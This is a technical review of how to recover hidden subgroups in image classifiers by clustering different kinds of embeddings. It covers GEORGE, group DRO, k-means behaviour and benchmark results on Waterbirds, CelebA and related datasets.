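# Which embedding to cluster when inferring hidden groups: task-trained, self-supervised or foundation-model features

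## Hidden groups and the three kinds of embedding that can be clustered

Researchers usually judge an image classifier by its average accuracy, the share of test pictures it gets right. A classifier with a high average can still do far worse on one kind of picture. The standard demonstration uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of open water or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background, so only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land.

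Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on these pictures in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy on the test set was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was only 60.0%. They weighted the average by each combination's share of the training set, because the test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds. The network made no errors on the training images, even in the rare combinations. It had fitted the few waterbirds on land in the training set without learning to recognise new ones reliably.

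The background in this example is a spurious attribute, a property that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. A group consists of the examples that share a class label and a value of that attribute, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The minority groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, where the background is not the one usually seen with the label. Some papers call these groups "bias-conflicting". *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) defines a spurious attribute more strictly. The attribute must be easier to learn than the label, and most of the examples that have it (typically at least 70%) must belong to one class.

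A classifier can also fail on a rare subclass, a kind of example that is merely infrequent within its class. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) uses the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, where the task is to decide whether a digit is below five, and removes 95% of the eights, so that they make up about 1.2% of their class. The network then has few eights to learn from, but nothing about an eight suggests the wrong answer in the way that a forest behind a gull suggests "landbird". *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tests these two situations separately, along with a third in which the labels of some subset contain unusually many mistakes.

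Outside benchmarks, the attribute is often unrecorded. Sohoni and colleagues cite a well-known chest X-ray model that was much worse at recognising a collapsed lung when the patient had no chest drain. The labels did not record who had a drain. Drains are the common treatment, so the patients without one are those for whom detection would matter.

### Two more datasets

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits annotated with 40 attributes. Sagawa and colleagues made hair colour the label and gender the spurious attribute. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men, about 6% of the blond faces. Dark-haired men and women are plentiful, so in practice the task has a single minority group. Unlike the Waterbirds images, these are real photographs, and nobody controlled how the attributes combine.

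Both datasets have two classes and one obvious attribute, and NICO++ is harder. In *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) collected 232,400 web images to test how well classifiers carry over to new contexts. The images show 80 object categories in varied contexts, such as a dog on grass or in water, and each was kept only if two annotators agreed on it. Yenamandra and colleagues turned the dataset into a test of spurious correlation by merging the categories into six broad classes (mammals, birds, plants, and vehicles of land, water and air) and tying each class to one of six contexts, for example mammals to rock, birds to grass and plants to dim lighting. That gives 36 groups, of which 30 are minority groups, five in every class. The three versions have correlations of 75%, 90% and 95%. In the 90% version, the training set has 1,280 birds on grass and 12 in dim lighting.

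Waterbirds and CelebA are still in use. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) tests on both, and on the digit task of Sohoni and colleagues.

### From clusters to a retrained classifier

If every training image came with its group, there would be a fairly direct remedy. Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, minimises the average loss over all examples, and in that average the 56 waterbirds on land count for little more than 1%. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is currently worst:

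$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\,:\,g_i=g}\ell(\theta;\,x_i,\,y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *g* runs over the groups, *n_g* is the number of training examples in group *g*, and ℓ is the loss on image *x_i* with label *y_i*. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and scales each training step by the weight of the example's group.

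Group DRO may not help when a large network can fit every training example, because every group's loss is then near zero and minimizing the largest loss changes little. On CelebA with standard settings, group DRO reached 41.1% accuracy in the worst group, the same as ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues got a benefit only after they stopped the network from fitting the training data perfectly. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%.

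All this presupposes group labels. Sohoni and colleagues proposed a way to do without them, a method called GEORGE that dates from 2020, and most of the work on which embedding to cluster varies one step of it. An embedding is the vector that a network assigns to an input, usually the activations of its last layer before the output. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Pass every training image through some network and keep its embedding. In GEORGE the network is a classifier trained in the ordinary way on the task's own labels.
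2. Take one class at a time and cluster its embeddings. The class labels are already known, and clustering everything together might only rediscover them.
3. Use each image's cluster number as if it were its group. These are pseudo-group labels.
4. Train a new classifier with group DRO over the pseudo-groups.

GEORGE also assigns the validation images to the clusters and keeps the version of the new classifier that does best on its worst cluster. No step needs true group labels, whereas several well-known methods, as Garg and colleagues point out, train without them but still need them on the validation set.

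The network in step 1 can be unrelated to the classifier in step 4. Because it is used only to embed the images in a way that separates the hidden groups, another network can replace it.

The groups also need not be perfect. In a supplementary experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues withheld gender from group DRO and instead supplied a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and four distractors, such as eyeglasses and an oval face. This produced 64 groups instead of four. Accuracy in the worst of the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the right groups and 37.8% with ordinary training. It is less clear how well this result carries over to clusters, since an annotated attribute like lipstick is a cleaner signal than most clusters will be.

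The clustering method is usually k-means, a Gaussian mixture or a variant of one of them. K-means starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its assigned points, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. A Gaussian mixture treats each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud with its own centre, spread and share of the data. It gives each point a probability of belonging to each cloud, whereas k-means assigns each point to a single cluster. The mixture is fitted by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between updating these probabilities and refitting the clouds to them.

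Sohoni and colleagues first tried standard clustering methods and saw in plots that these often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. Small clusters are frequently the ones that matter when inferring hidden groups. They therefore compressed the embeddings to fewer dimensions, split the data into more clusters than seemed necessary, and discarded the splits that looked spurious. They chose the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which compares how close a point is to its own cluster with how close it is to the nearest other cluster.

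Some methods get pseudo-groups without clustering, by training a classifier and treating its mistakes as the minority group. Garg and colleagues work out when this should succeed. Suppose the background matches the label for 95% of images, and the classifier's prediction follows the background 98% of the time. Then minority examples, which are 5% of the data, make up about 72% of the errors. But this method only divides each class into two groups. In NICO++, where a class has five minority groups, it would still need to separate birds in water from birds in dim lighting, which clustering can in principle do.

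### What each embedding was trained on

A task-trained model has learned to predict the task's class labels from the task's own images by minimising average loss. In most of these experiments, the model had already been pretrained on other images. Sagawa and colleagues started their ResNet-50 from pretrained weights, and Yenamandra and colleagues started theirs from weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A "task-trained" embedding of Waterbirds therefore also draws on a good deal of general visual knowledge.

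A self-supervised encoder learns without labels, using a training task built from the data itself. A typical task is to produce similar vectors for two altered views of the same picture, such as two different crops. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) describes uLA, a method that uses a self-supervised network. uLA infers the hidden attribute from the network's predictions rather than by clustering its embedding, but it also relies on the network encoding the attribute without labels for it.

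Foundation models are networks trained on very large general collections of data and reused for many tasks. Two that recur in this literature are BiT and CLIP. BiT, short for Big Transfer, was trained on large sets of labelled photographs. CLIP is a vision-language model trained on pairs of images and texts from the web. It has one network for images and one for text, trained together to place an image and its caption close to each other in the same space. This also lets one describe a cluster of images in words by comparing it with candidate phrases.

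Papers use "pretrained" for both of the last two kinds. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* applies it to a self-supervised network, and Sohoni and colleagues apply it to BiT. It is better to ask separately what the network was trained to do and on which images. Self-supervision describes the training task, not the amount or origin of the data. A self-supervised encoder trained only on the Waterbirds images has seen nearly all its gulls and pelicans over water, and could in principle learn to associate these birds with water without ever seeing a label. An encoder trained the same way on a vast collection of web photographs would see birds in many more settings, and in this comparison it belongs with the foundation models. A vision-language objective does not imply general web data either. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained their own CLIP-style networks on chest X-rays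 and on recordings of brain activity, each paired with text.

### Measuring success

The final test of the pipeline is worst-group accuracy, the retrained classifier's accuracy on the true group where it does worst. Benchmarks include the true group labels needed to compute it. Worst-group accuracy depends on many factors besides the embedding, including the strength of regularisation in group DRO, so most papers also examine the clusters directly.

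Precision and recall compare a true group with the cluster that matches it best. Precision is the share of the cluster's members that belong to the group, and recall is the share of the group that falls in the cluster. If a cluster holds 200 waterbird images, including 50 of the 56 waterbirds on land, its recall for that group is 89% and its precision is 25%, five times what a random draw of waterbirds would give. Precision of this order can be useful, since Sohoni and colleagues saw worst-group accuracy rise even where precision was far below 100%.

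Precision-at-10 is the proportion of a cluster's ten most confidently assigned members that belong to the true group. One takes the highest score that any cluster gets for each group, then averages these scores over the groups. Eyuboglu and colleagues used the measure for *Domino*, and Yenamandra and colleagues adopted it because a person can look through ten pictures. That suits someone who wants to find out what a model gets wrong. It is a weaker guide to retraining, because all ten members can belong to the group while most of the group is in other clusters.

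Sohoni and colleagues cluster the task-trained model's own features. They argue that a classifier that does worse on one subclass than on another must already separate the two to some degree. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* takes the hidden attribute from a self-supervised network. Because that network stays fixed, it can also guide the choice of settings when no validation image has a group label. Eyuboglu and colleagues prefer a model trained on images and text together, because the text gives its embeddings the semantic knowledge needed to form groups that a person would recognise.

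## Why an attribute that is present in an embedding may still not form clusters

An embedding can contain a hidden attribute and still not cluster by it. Researchers usually check for an attribute with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen embedding using examples labelled with the attribute. If a probe can tell land backgrounds from water backgrounds, some direction in the embedding separates the two. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018), which is about brain recordings, gives the usual interpretation, that the information is in a format that a later stage of processing could read out directly.

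A clustering algorithm has no labels to identify the direction that encodes the attribute. K-means places centres to minimise the total squared distance from points to their assigned centres, so it tends to divide the data along whatever accounts for most of the variation. For clustering to recover the attribute, it must dominate the variation in the embedding as well as be readable from it.

A network can learn an attribute perfectly even though that attribute explains little of the variance in its embedding. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network on strings of 32 binary inputs to report two features at once. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly on new data.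 Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%, according to the follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*. A plot of the two directions of greatest variance shows two distinct clusters, which match the easy feature and are almost unrelated to the hard one.

A probe can score well on a simple attribute even when the network is untrained. In the 2024 experiments, a probe read the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy from a network with random weights.

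Lampinen and colleagues found that simpler features, and features the network learns earlier, usually take up more of the variance. This helps when clustering a task-trained model's embedding, since a spurious attribute is often easier to learn than the label (Yenamandra and colleagues make this part of the definition). One exception involves ResNets, which most of this literature uses. On synthetic images of single objects, ResNets represented shape most strongly, although it was the slowest feature to learn, whereas convolutional networks without residual connections most strongly represented colour, the easiest to learn. When the images held three objects, both kinds of network represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

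Those networks were trained to predict every feature, whereas a bird classifier isn't trained to predict the background. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) studied features that predict the label to different degrees. When the easy feature was the better predictor, the hard one became difficult to recover from the embedding, even with a nonlinear decoder. So an attribute may be hard to decode from an embedding, as well as failing to form clusters.

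### An example with two attributes

In a simple model of the waterbirds alone, the background moves the embedding by +s for water and −s for land, and a share p of the birds are on land. An irrelevant attribute, such as whether the bird faces left or right, moves the embedding by ±t in a perpendicular direction. On each background, half the birds face each way. Without noise, the data lie on the four corners of a rectangle.

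The average position along the background axis is (1 − 2p)s, so the variance along that axis is s² − (1 − 2p)²s², which simplifies to 4p(1 − p)s². Along the other axis it is t². Splitting the birds by background removes all the variance along the first axis and leaves t². Splitting them by the way they face removes t² and leaves the rest. The best two-cluster solution is whichever leaves less, so k-means should find the background when

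$$4p(1-p)\,s^2 > t^2$$

If half the birds are on land, the factor 4p(1 − p) is 1 and the clusters follow the attribute with the larger displacement. At p = 0.05 the factor is 0.19, so s has to exceed about 2.3t.

Now set t = 1. With s = 2 the background contributes a variance of 0.76 against 1 for the irrelevant attribute, and k-means sorts the birds by the way they face. With s = 3 it contributes 1.71 against 1, and k-means finds the background. (The only other straight cut separates one corner from the other three. It removes at most 0.94 when s = 2 and 0.99 when s = 3, so it never wins.)

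At s = 2, the background moves the embedding twice as far as the irrelevant attribute does, yet the clusters still don't follow the background. With noise of standard deviation 0.3, a boundary halfway between the two backgrounds is still more than six standard deviations from either, so a probe makes practically no mistakes at s = 2 or at s = 3.

K-means only improves on a starting guess, and in this example both splits are stable once it reaches them. With a lucky start, it could therefore split the data by background at s = 2. But the usual practice is to run the algorithm several times and keep the tightest solution, which would discard that split.

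An embedding that strongly encodes the spurious attribute is better for inferring hidden groups, even if this is undesirable in a classifier, so some methods deliberately make the model more biased before clustering.

### Noise and rarity

A little noise, equal in all directions, adds about the same amount to the variance left within clusters by each split, so it doesn't change which split leaves less. Larger noise can change this, partly because k-means can split along a direction that contains only noise. Splitting a normal distribution of variance σ² at its mean removes about 0.64σ². K-means can therefore split the data by smooth variation in lighting or pose, which contains no groups, instead of by background. At p = 0.05, splitting by background removes more variance than splitting along such a direction only if s is more than about 1.8σ.

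Noise along the background axis distorts the small group's cluster more than the large group's. Along that axis alone, with s = 2, a noise standard deviation of 1 and 5% of the birds on land, a boundary halfway between the backgrounds misclassifies only 2.3% of each group, so a probe still does well. But if k-means starts from the two true centres, the misclassified birds on water make up nearly a third of the "land" cluster, because far more birds are on water than on land. They shift the cluster's centre towards the water, which moves the boundary in the same direction and adds more birds on water to the cluster. This stops when the "land" cluster holds about 31% of all the birds, and only 16% of the birds in it are actually on land. With s = 3 and the same noise, too few birds are misclassified at the start to cause this shift, and the clusters stay close to the true groups.

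This is an instance of the "uniform effect", the tendency of k-means to produce clusters of similar size. *Hearing Lips in Noise* (2023), a paper on speech recognition, describes the same drift of the minority centre, and *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) reports the problem in most variants of the algorithm. The effect comes from the objective that k-means minimises. *Clustering* (2018) explains that splitting a dense cloud can lower the total, because so many points in one cluster add a lot to it. The imbalance needn't be extreme. In *Expectation Distance-based Distributional Clustering for Noise-Robustness* (2021), k-means correctly assigned 73% of the points in three visibly distinct clouds of 2,000, 500 and 500 points, compared with the 67% it would have scored by putting every point in one cluster.

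Rarity may also weaken the encoding. When Lampinen and colleagues made a feature present in 10% of the examples instead of 50%, it explained less of the variance, though the network still predicted it perfectly. Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a feature that shifts the embedding by the same distance produces only 36% as much variance when it is present in 10% of examples as when it is present in 50%.

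Hidden groups can be much rarer than this. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, built datasets in which a class might have 490 ordinary examples and 10 exceptions. They clustered attribution maps, which show the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, so their results are only indirect evidence about embeddings. K-means and the other automatic methods they tried "almost never" produced usable groups, which they suspect was because the groups differed so much in size. Yet on their simplest dataset, the groups were visible in a two-dimensional plot of the same data, and the boundaries they drew by hand matched the true groups almost perfectly. On CelebA, the faces in the plots often grouped by background colour instead of gender.

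### Why one class at a time

In the worked example, clustering within a class removes species as a competing attribute, and species would probably be the strongest attribute in a task-trained embedding. Another reason to cluster within classes, given in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), is that the benchmarks define the spurious attribute relative to the class label, so groups found within classes match the benchmarks' structure.

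Pooling the classes helps because about a quarter of all Waterbirds training images have a water background, which raises the factor 4p(1 − p) from 0.19 within a single class to about 0.77. But class and background nearly coincide in the pooled data, so a split between the two large groups separates both at once. Images where the two don't match are then grouped by background or by species, depending on which changes the embedding more.

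Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, turn this to their advantage. In their model of the data, the class moves the embedding by ±1 and the spurious attribute by ±B, and the two agree with probability ρ. They compute the centre of each class and check which centre each example is nearest to. Since most waterbirds are on water, the waterbird centre lies well towards the water side, and a waterbird on land ends up closer to the landbird centre whenever

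$$(2\rho-1)\,B^2 > 1$$

At ρ = 0.95, this needs a B of only about 1.05. Rarity now helps, because more lopsided data puts the centres further apart along the background axis. Irrelevant attributes also drop out if they are equally common in both classes. However, the spurious attribute has to be stronger than the class signal, and the method can only split a class in two. It also depends on the class labels, so it isn't clustering in the usual sense.

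### More clusters, other algorithms and compression

When s = 2, adding a third cluster lets k-means give the waterbirds on land a cluster of their own and split the birds on water between the other two by the direction they face. This happens when s² > t²/(2(1 − p)), or s > 0.73t at p = 0.05, and the threshold barely depends on how rare the group is. Sohoni and colleagues over-cluster for this reason.

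A real embedding contains many irrelevant attributes, and nobody knows beforehand how many clusters are needed to separate the hidden groups despite them. Using too many clusters also causes problems. Sohoni and colleagues found that spurious small clusters made their estimates of worst-case performance too pessimistic and unstable. In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) clustered pretrained features and generated extra images for the small clusters. Very similar images could be split among several small clusters, each of which then received extra weight, so they merged clusters that their image generator had learned to represent in nearly the same way. They also warn that some small clusters may reflect pose or lighting.

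A Gaussian mixture is less biased toward equal-sized clusters than k-means. Fitted to the worked example at s = 2 with small noise, the best two-component mixture separates the data by background, because it can give one component 5% of the data and the other 95%, and stretch both along the irrelevant direction. It is less clear that this helps in practice. A network's last layer typically has hundreds of dimensions or more, and the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set are too few to estimate a component's shape in that many dimensions. Sohoni and colleagues observed that mixtures missed small clusters much as k-means did.

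Compressing the embedding first can help or hurt, depending on what the compression preserves. Principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variance, so it favours the attributes that already dominate. In the worked example at s = 2, keeping a single component removes the background. Lampinen and colleagues saw this in their trained network. The top two components were enough for perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

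UMAP, which Sohoni and colleagues apply before clustering, instead draws a low-dimensional map designed to keep each point near its original neighbours, giving less weight to the distances between far-apart clusters. A small cluster can then appear separate even if it adds little to the total variance. Sohoni and colleagues report better results with UMAP. Delzer and Bender also saw sharper separation with it, but it often split the majority group into several pieces, which is misleading if one doesn't know how many groups to expect. With t-SNE, which also prioritises keeping neighbours together, Lampinen and colleagues could see the hard feature somewhat better when there was one easy feature, but the hard feature became difficult to find again once they added enough other easy ones.

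### Does a gap in accuracy mean the groups are separable?

A task-trained model may not encode the hidden attribute strongly, but Sohoni and colleagues infer some separation between subclasses from a gap in accuracy. The model's prediction depends only on the embedding, so if two subclasses had the same distribution in the embedding, the model would be equally accurate on both. If its accuracy differs, the distributions must differ too, and the larger the gap, the more they must differ.

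In their example, two equally large subclasses have training accuracies of 90% and 60%. If the examples are split into those the model classifies correctly and those it gets wrong, the first subclass makes up 60% of the correct examples and the second makes up 80% of the mistakes. This split needs no assumption about the shape of the data, and it applies to the groups that need help, those on which the model does badly.

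However, the 80% figure assumes that the subclasses are the same size. If the weaker one is only 5% of the class, it makes up about 17% of the mistakes. That is still more than three times its share of the class, but most of the mistakes now come from the other subclass.

Two subclasses can have different distributions in an embedding without forming two clusters. Suppose both are bell-shaped with the same spread along the direction that decides the prediction. If accuracy is 90% on one and 60% on the other, their centres are only about one standard deviation apart. Two equally large subclasses show two peaks only when their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Accuracies of 99% and 60% put the centres about 2.1 standard deviations apart, but there would still be no second peak if one subclass made up only 5% of the points. An accuracy gap therefore guarantees something closer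 to readability than to dominance.

Sohoni and colleagues partly address this. As an alternative to clustering the full embedding, they cluster only its component perpendicular to the decision boundary, where they expect subclasses with very different losses to be more separable. In the worked example, this sets t to zero, which removes the irrelevant attribute. But it can't create a gap in a single continuous cloud, and k-means will still cut that cloud somewhere.

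Another problem is that the illustration uses training accuracy, and large networks often make no training errors, as with Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. Delzer and Bender trained ResNet-18 classifiers from scratch on nine datasets, and on seven of them worst-group accuracy was 100% in training but between 1% and 42% on the test sets. The argument still holds for the test images, where the gap is large, but the pipeline clusters the training images, and the network may have moved the few exceptions among these to the right side of the boundary by memorising them.

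One can look for traces of memorisation instead. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* assumes a fully trained model, blurs each training image enough to remove fine detail but keep coarse structure and colour, and records whether the predicted class changes. Within each class, the images whose prediction changes form one pseudo-group and the rest form the other. The method relies on the model still treating the two groups differently after it has learned to classify both correctly.

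Perfect training accuracy doesn't show that the groups have merged, either. The worked example involved no mistakes, and a network could classify every waterbird correctly while keeping those on land far from those on water in the embedding. When training accuracy is perfect, the accuracy gap doesn't indicate whether the groups have merged or stayed separate, so one has to cluster the features to find out.

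## The case for clustering the task-trained model's own features

Images in the same class differ in many ways, most of which do not harm a classifier. Images of waterbirds, for example, vary in background, species, pose, lighting and the bird's size in the frame. The argument for clustering the task-trained model's own features is that training has already filtered these attributes for relevance. The goal is to find the groups on which this particular classifier fails. If it fails on them because it relies on some attribute, its features must encode that attribute. Training a network for another purpose does not specifically select for the attributes that cause this classifier's errors.

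### How a shortcut separates the groups

Sohoni and colleagues give an artificial example in which two numbers describe each image. The first can stand for the background and the second mostly for the bird. In one class, the common group is centred at (4, 4) and the rare group at (−4, 2). The other class has the signs reversed, with the common group at (−4, −4) and the rare group at (4, −2). Sohoni and colleagues prove that as the rare groups and the noise both shrink, ordinary training of a linear classifier ends up giving the two numbers equal weight.

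The common group is then 5.7 units on the correct side of the boundary and the rare group is 1.4 units on the wrong side, so accuracy on the rare group falls towards zero. Group DRO with the true groups gives the second number four times the weight of the first, with the opposite sign, which puts both groups 2.9 units on the correct side.

On the same data, the groups are 7.1 units apart along the direction that decides the prediction for the flawed classifier and 0 units apart for the robust one, so a better classifier would be less useful for finding the groups.

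Training a deep network shapes its features as well as the final direction. In *Correct-N-Contrast*, Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) coloured a chosen share of the handwritten digits in each of five classes with that class's own colour, then trained a small convolutional network to predict the class. When colour and class were unrelated, a UMAP plot of the features showed clusters of digits. When 95% of the images had their class's colour, the plot showed strong grouping by colour, although the network was trained only to predict digits. Worst-group accuracy fell sharply in networks whose features carried more information about colour than about the digit.

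This reasoning is weaker for a rare subclass such as the eights. No shortcut is involved, so the network needn't encode them as a distinct group.

### How GEORGE finds its clusters

Sohoni and colleagues' method, GEORGE, follows the pipeline described earlier and ends with group DRO. Most of its detail is in how it gets the clusters:

1. Train the classifier in the ordinary way, once with standard settings and once with much stronger regularisation. On Waterbirds, the second version has 10,000 times the weight decay (the penalty on large weights) and a hundredth of the learning rate.
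2. Reduce each image's features to two numbers with UMAP, or to one number, the "loss component", which is the position of the features perpendicular to the decision boundary.
3. Within each class, fit Gaussian mixtures with two to ten clusters. Keep the classifier, the reduction and the number of clusters that give the highest silhouette score.
4. Over-cluster, by splitting each cluster into five. A piece becomes a cluster of its own if its points have a better silhouette score than before and there are enough of them.

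Sohoni and colleagues also tried fixing the number of clusters per class on the digit task. Worst-group accuracy was 95.0% with two clusters, 96.3% with five and 90.8% with a hundred.

However, on Waterbirds and CelebA, the two standard tests of spurious correlation, the procedure chose the loss component of the strongly regularised classifier. It doesn't over-cluster this component, because the component is one-dimensional. With two classes, the loss component is just the classifier's score on a different scale, so GEORGE grouped the images of each class by how confidently the classifier got them right or wrong. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that this roughly amounts to picking out the mistakes and near-mistakes, and call it "a crude but effective heuristic".

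The results therefore support the idea that a biased classifier's behaviour reveals hidden groups, but they provide little evidence on whether its full embedding forms clusters. A single score also can't separate two minority groups that are equally hard for the classifier.

Mislabelled images are another problem, because they too end up on the wrong side of the boundary. Sohoni and colleagues corrupted some labels and found that GEORGE, modified to discard small clusters, still worked on digits and skin lesions as long as each class had fewer mislabelled images than its smallest subclass had members. They didn't try this on Waterbirds, where the smallest group is about 1% of the data.

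### Results on four datasets

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for three of the datasets. The models are ResNet-50s for the photographs and a four-layer convolutional network for the digits.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | GEORGE | Group DRO with true groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 63.3 | 76.2 | 89.9 |
| Digits with few eights | 93.9 | 95.7 | 96.8 |
| CelebA | 40.3 | 53.7 | 89.3 |

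The 89.9% for Waterbirds comes from Zhang and colleagues' runs of group DRO, and all the other figures are from Sohoni and colleagues. By these figures, GEORGE closed about half of the gap on Waterbirds, over 60% of a small gap on the digits, and just over a quarter of the gap on CelebA. Overall accuracy fell slightly, for example from 97.3% to 95.7% on Waterbirds.

Part of the shortfall on Waterbirds came from choosing the wrong version of the retrained classifier. When Sohoni and colleagues chose the version using the true validation groups, GEORGE reached 83.8%, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. It still reached 83.3% without group labels when they left the validation set evenly split between backgrounds instead of reweighting it to match the training set. On CelebA, using the true validation groups raised GEORGE only to 54.9%, so the shortfall there had another cause.

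Sohoni and colleagues also ran two controls, one using the class labels as group DRO's groups and the other using random groups of the same sizes as the true ones. They report that GEORGE did poorly on CelebA even against these controls. The rise from 40.3% to 53.7% is therefore weak evidence that the clusters were useful, since group DRO and its stronger regularisation can help without informative groups.

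In the fourth dataset, the classifier labels photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Its overall AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one, was 0.957. About half of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to recognise, and GEORGE almost always separated these from the rest. In 70% of runs, it also split the benign images without a patch. At least 77% of the lesions in one of the new clusters had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in each of the other clusters.

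Sohoni and colleagues hadn't defined this group beforehand, and a hospital would want to know about it, since the classifier's AUROC on it was only 0.875. Finding it is probably their best evidence for the task-trained embedding, because the clusters came from the UMAP features rather than the score alone. But retraining with GEORGE barely changed the AUROC on the biopsied lesions (0.876), and group DRO with the true patch labels didn't improve it either. These lesions may simply be hard to classify, in which case no choice of embedding would help.

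### How good the clusters were

Sohoni and colleagues report the precision and recall that a cluster achieved in at least a given share of runs, so these figures are minimums for those runs, not averages. The last row, for the BiT features, comes from an experiment described below.

| Group | Share of its class | Precision | Recall | Share of runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 | 100% |
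| Landbirds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 | 100% |
| Digit eight | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 | 80% |
| Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 | 100% |
| Blond men, BiT features | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 | 100% |

Every cluster has a higher concentration of the group than the class as a whole, even for the eights, where the reasoning about shortcuts doesn't apply. But on Waterbirds and CelebA, the task-trained clusters contain many other images along with nearly the whole group. Based on the table, the cluster for waterbirds on land would hold about 51 of the group's 56 images, plus some 220 waterbirds on water.

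Group DRO gives every member of a cluster the same weight, so low precision limits how much it can help. Suppose each class has two clusters and group DRO weights them equally. Blond men would then receive about 7.5% of the weight in their class, up from 6% without reweighting. Even if their cluster received all the weight, they would receive only 14%. The corresponding figures for waterbirds on land are about 10% and 19%, up from 5%. With the BiT clusters, blond men would receive about 47% under equal weights, close to the 50% that the true groups would give them.

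Low precision does less harm when the goal is only to detect whether a hidden group exists. On Waterbirds, the ordinary classifier's accuracy was 97.3% overall, 76.8% on the worst cluster and 63.3% on the worst true group. The clusters revealed the accuracy gap without group labels, though they understated it.

The architecture also matters. On the digits, Sohoni and colleagues compared their convolutional network with a fully connected one. The convolutional network's features formed clear clusters for the individual digits below five, while the fully connected network's features separated them much less, although both had learned the same task.

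### Where BiT did better, and where it did worse

Sohoni and colleagues also report the main evidence against their default of clustering task-trained features. They replaced those features with ones from BiT, the large network pretrained on labelled photographs, and left the group DRO step unchanged. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 53.7% to 87.3%, nearly the 89.3% achieved with the true groups. Among non-blond faces, where men and women are almost equally common, the BiT clusters matched gender about 95% of the time.

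On Waterbirds, the digits and the skin lesions, BiT did worse than the task-trained features, both in finding the poorly performing groups and in the final result. On the digits, it never gave the eights a cluster of their own. Sohoni and colleagues conclude that BiT is "not a panacea", and suggest that on these datasets the task-specific information in the trained classifier is important for finding meaningful clusters. (Their silhouette score would have rejected BiT even on CelebA.)

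That explanation is plausible for the digits and skin lesions, which look little like the photographs BiT was trained on, but it is less convincing for Waterbirds. A network trained on a huge number of photographs can presumably tell a forest from a lake, so BiT's features probably include the background. More likely, k-means divides the birds by something else because the background doesn't dominate those features. Training on the task may help by making the other attributes less prominent, rather than by adding information that BiT lacks.

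The comparison also changed the clustering method and the number of features, along with the embedding. For BiT, Sohoni and colleagues ran k-means on all 2,048 features, because this worked somewhat better than reducing them with UMAP first. For the task-trained model on CelebA, they fitted a Gaussian mixture to the classifier's score, a single number per image. The jump from 53.7% to 87.3% therefore shows that BiT's full features beat that score, but not whether the classifier's full features encode gender or whether k-means would have found it there.

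### Clustering the full features on CelebA

Seo, Lee and Han (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, ran something close to the missing experiment. They trained a ResNet-18 on CelebA for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and plotted its features for the faces that weren't blond. Men and women occupied largely different regions, although the network had never seen a gender label. They then ran k-means within each class, with the number of clusters set to eight, and trained a second network with a weight for each cluster *k*:

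$$\omega_k = \frac{\text{average loss in cluster } k}{N_k}$$

Here *N_k* is the number of images in the cluster. Each image receives its cluster's weight, so a cluster's total influence depends on its average loss, not its size. The second network updates the weights as it trains.

Worst-group accuracy for blond hair rose from 41.0% to 82.5%, compared with 87.9% for group DRO with true gender labels. Seo and colleagues repeated the experiment with other CelebA attributes as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. Across the 22 tasks in their main table, average worst-group accuracy rose from 39.9% to 69.8%, about the same as group DRO with the true groups (69.7%). The gain on Waterbirds was smaller, from 62.4% to 71.4%, compared with 80.8% for group DRO.

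These results suggest that a task-trained model's features can be useful on CelebA after all. However, much of the gain came from how Seo and colleagues weighted the clusters. With the same clusters, weighting by loss alone gave 57.4% for blond hair, weighting by size alone gave 76.6%, and using both gave the 82.5%. They liken the loss-only version to GEORGE, which scored a similar 53.7%, but the comparison is loose because GEORGE uses group DRO, which averages the loss within each group and so already prevents a large group from outweighing a small one through size alone.

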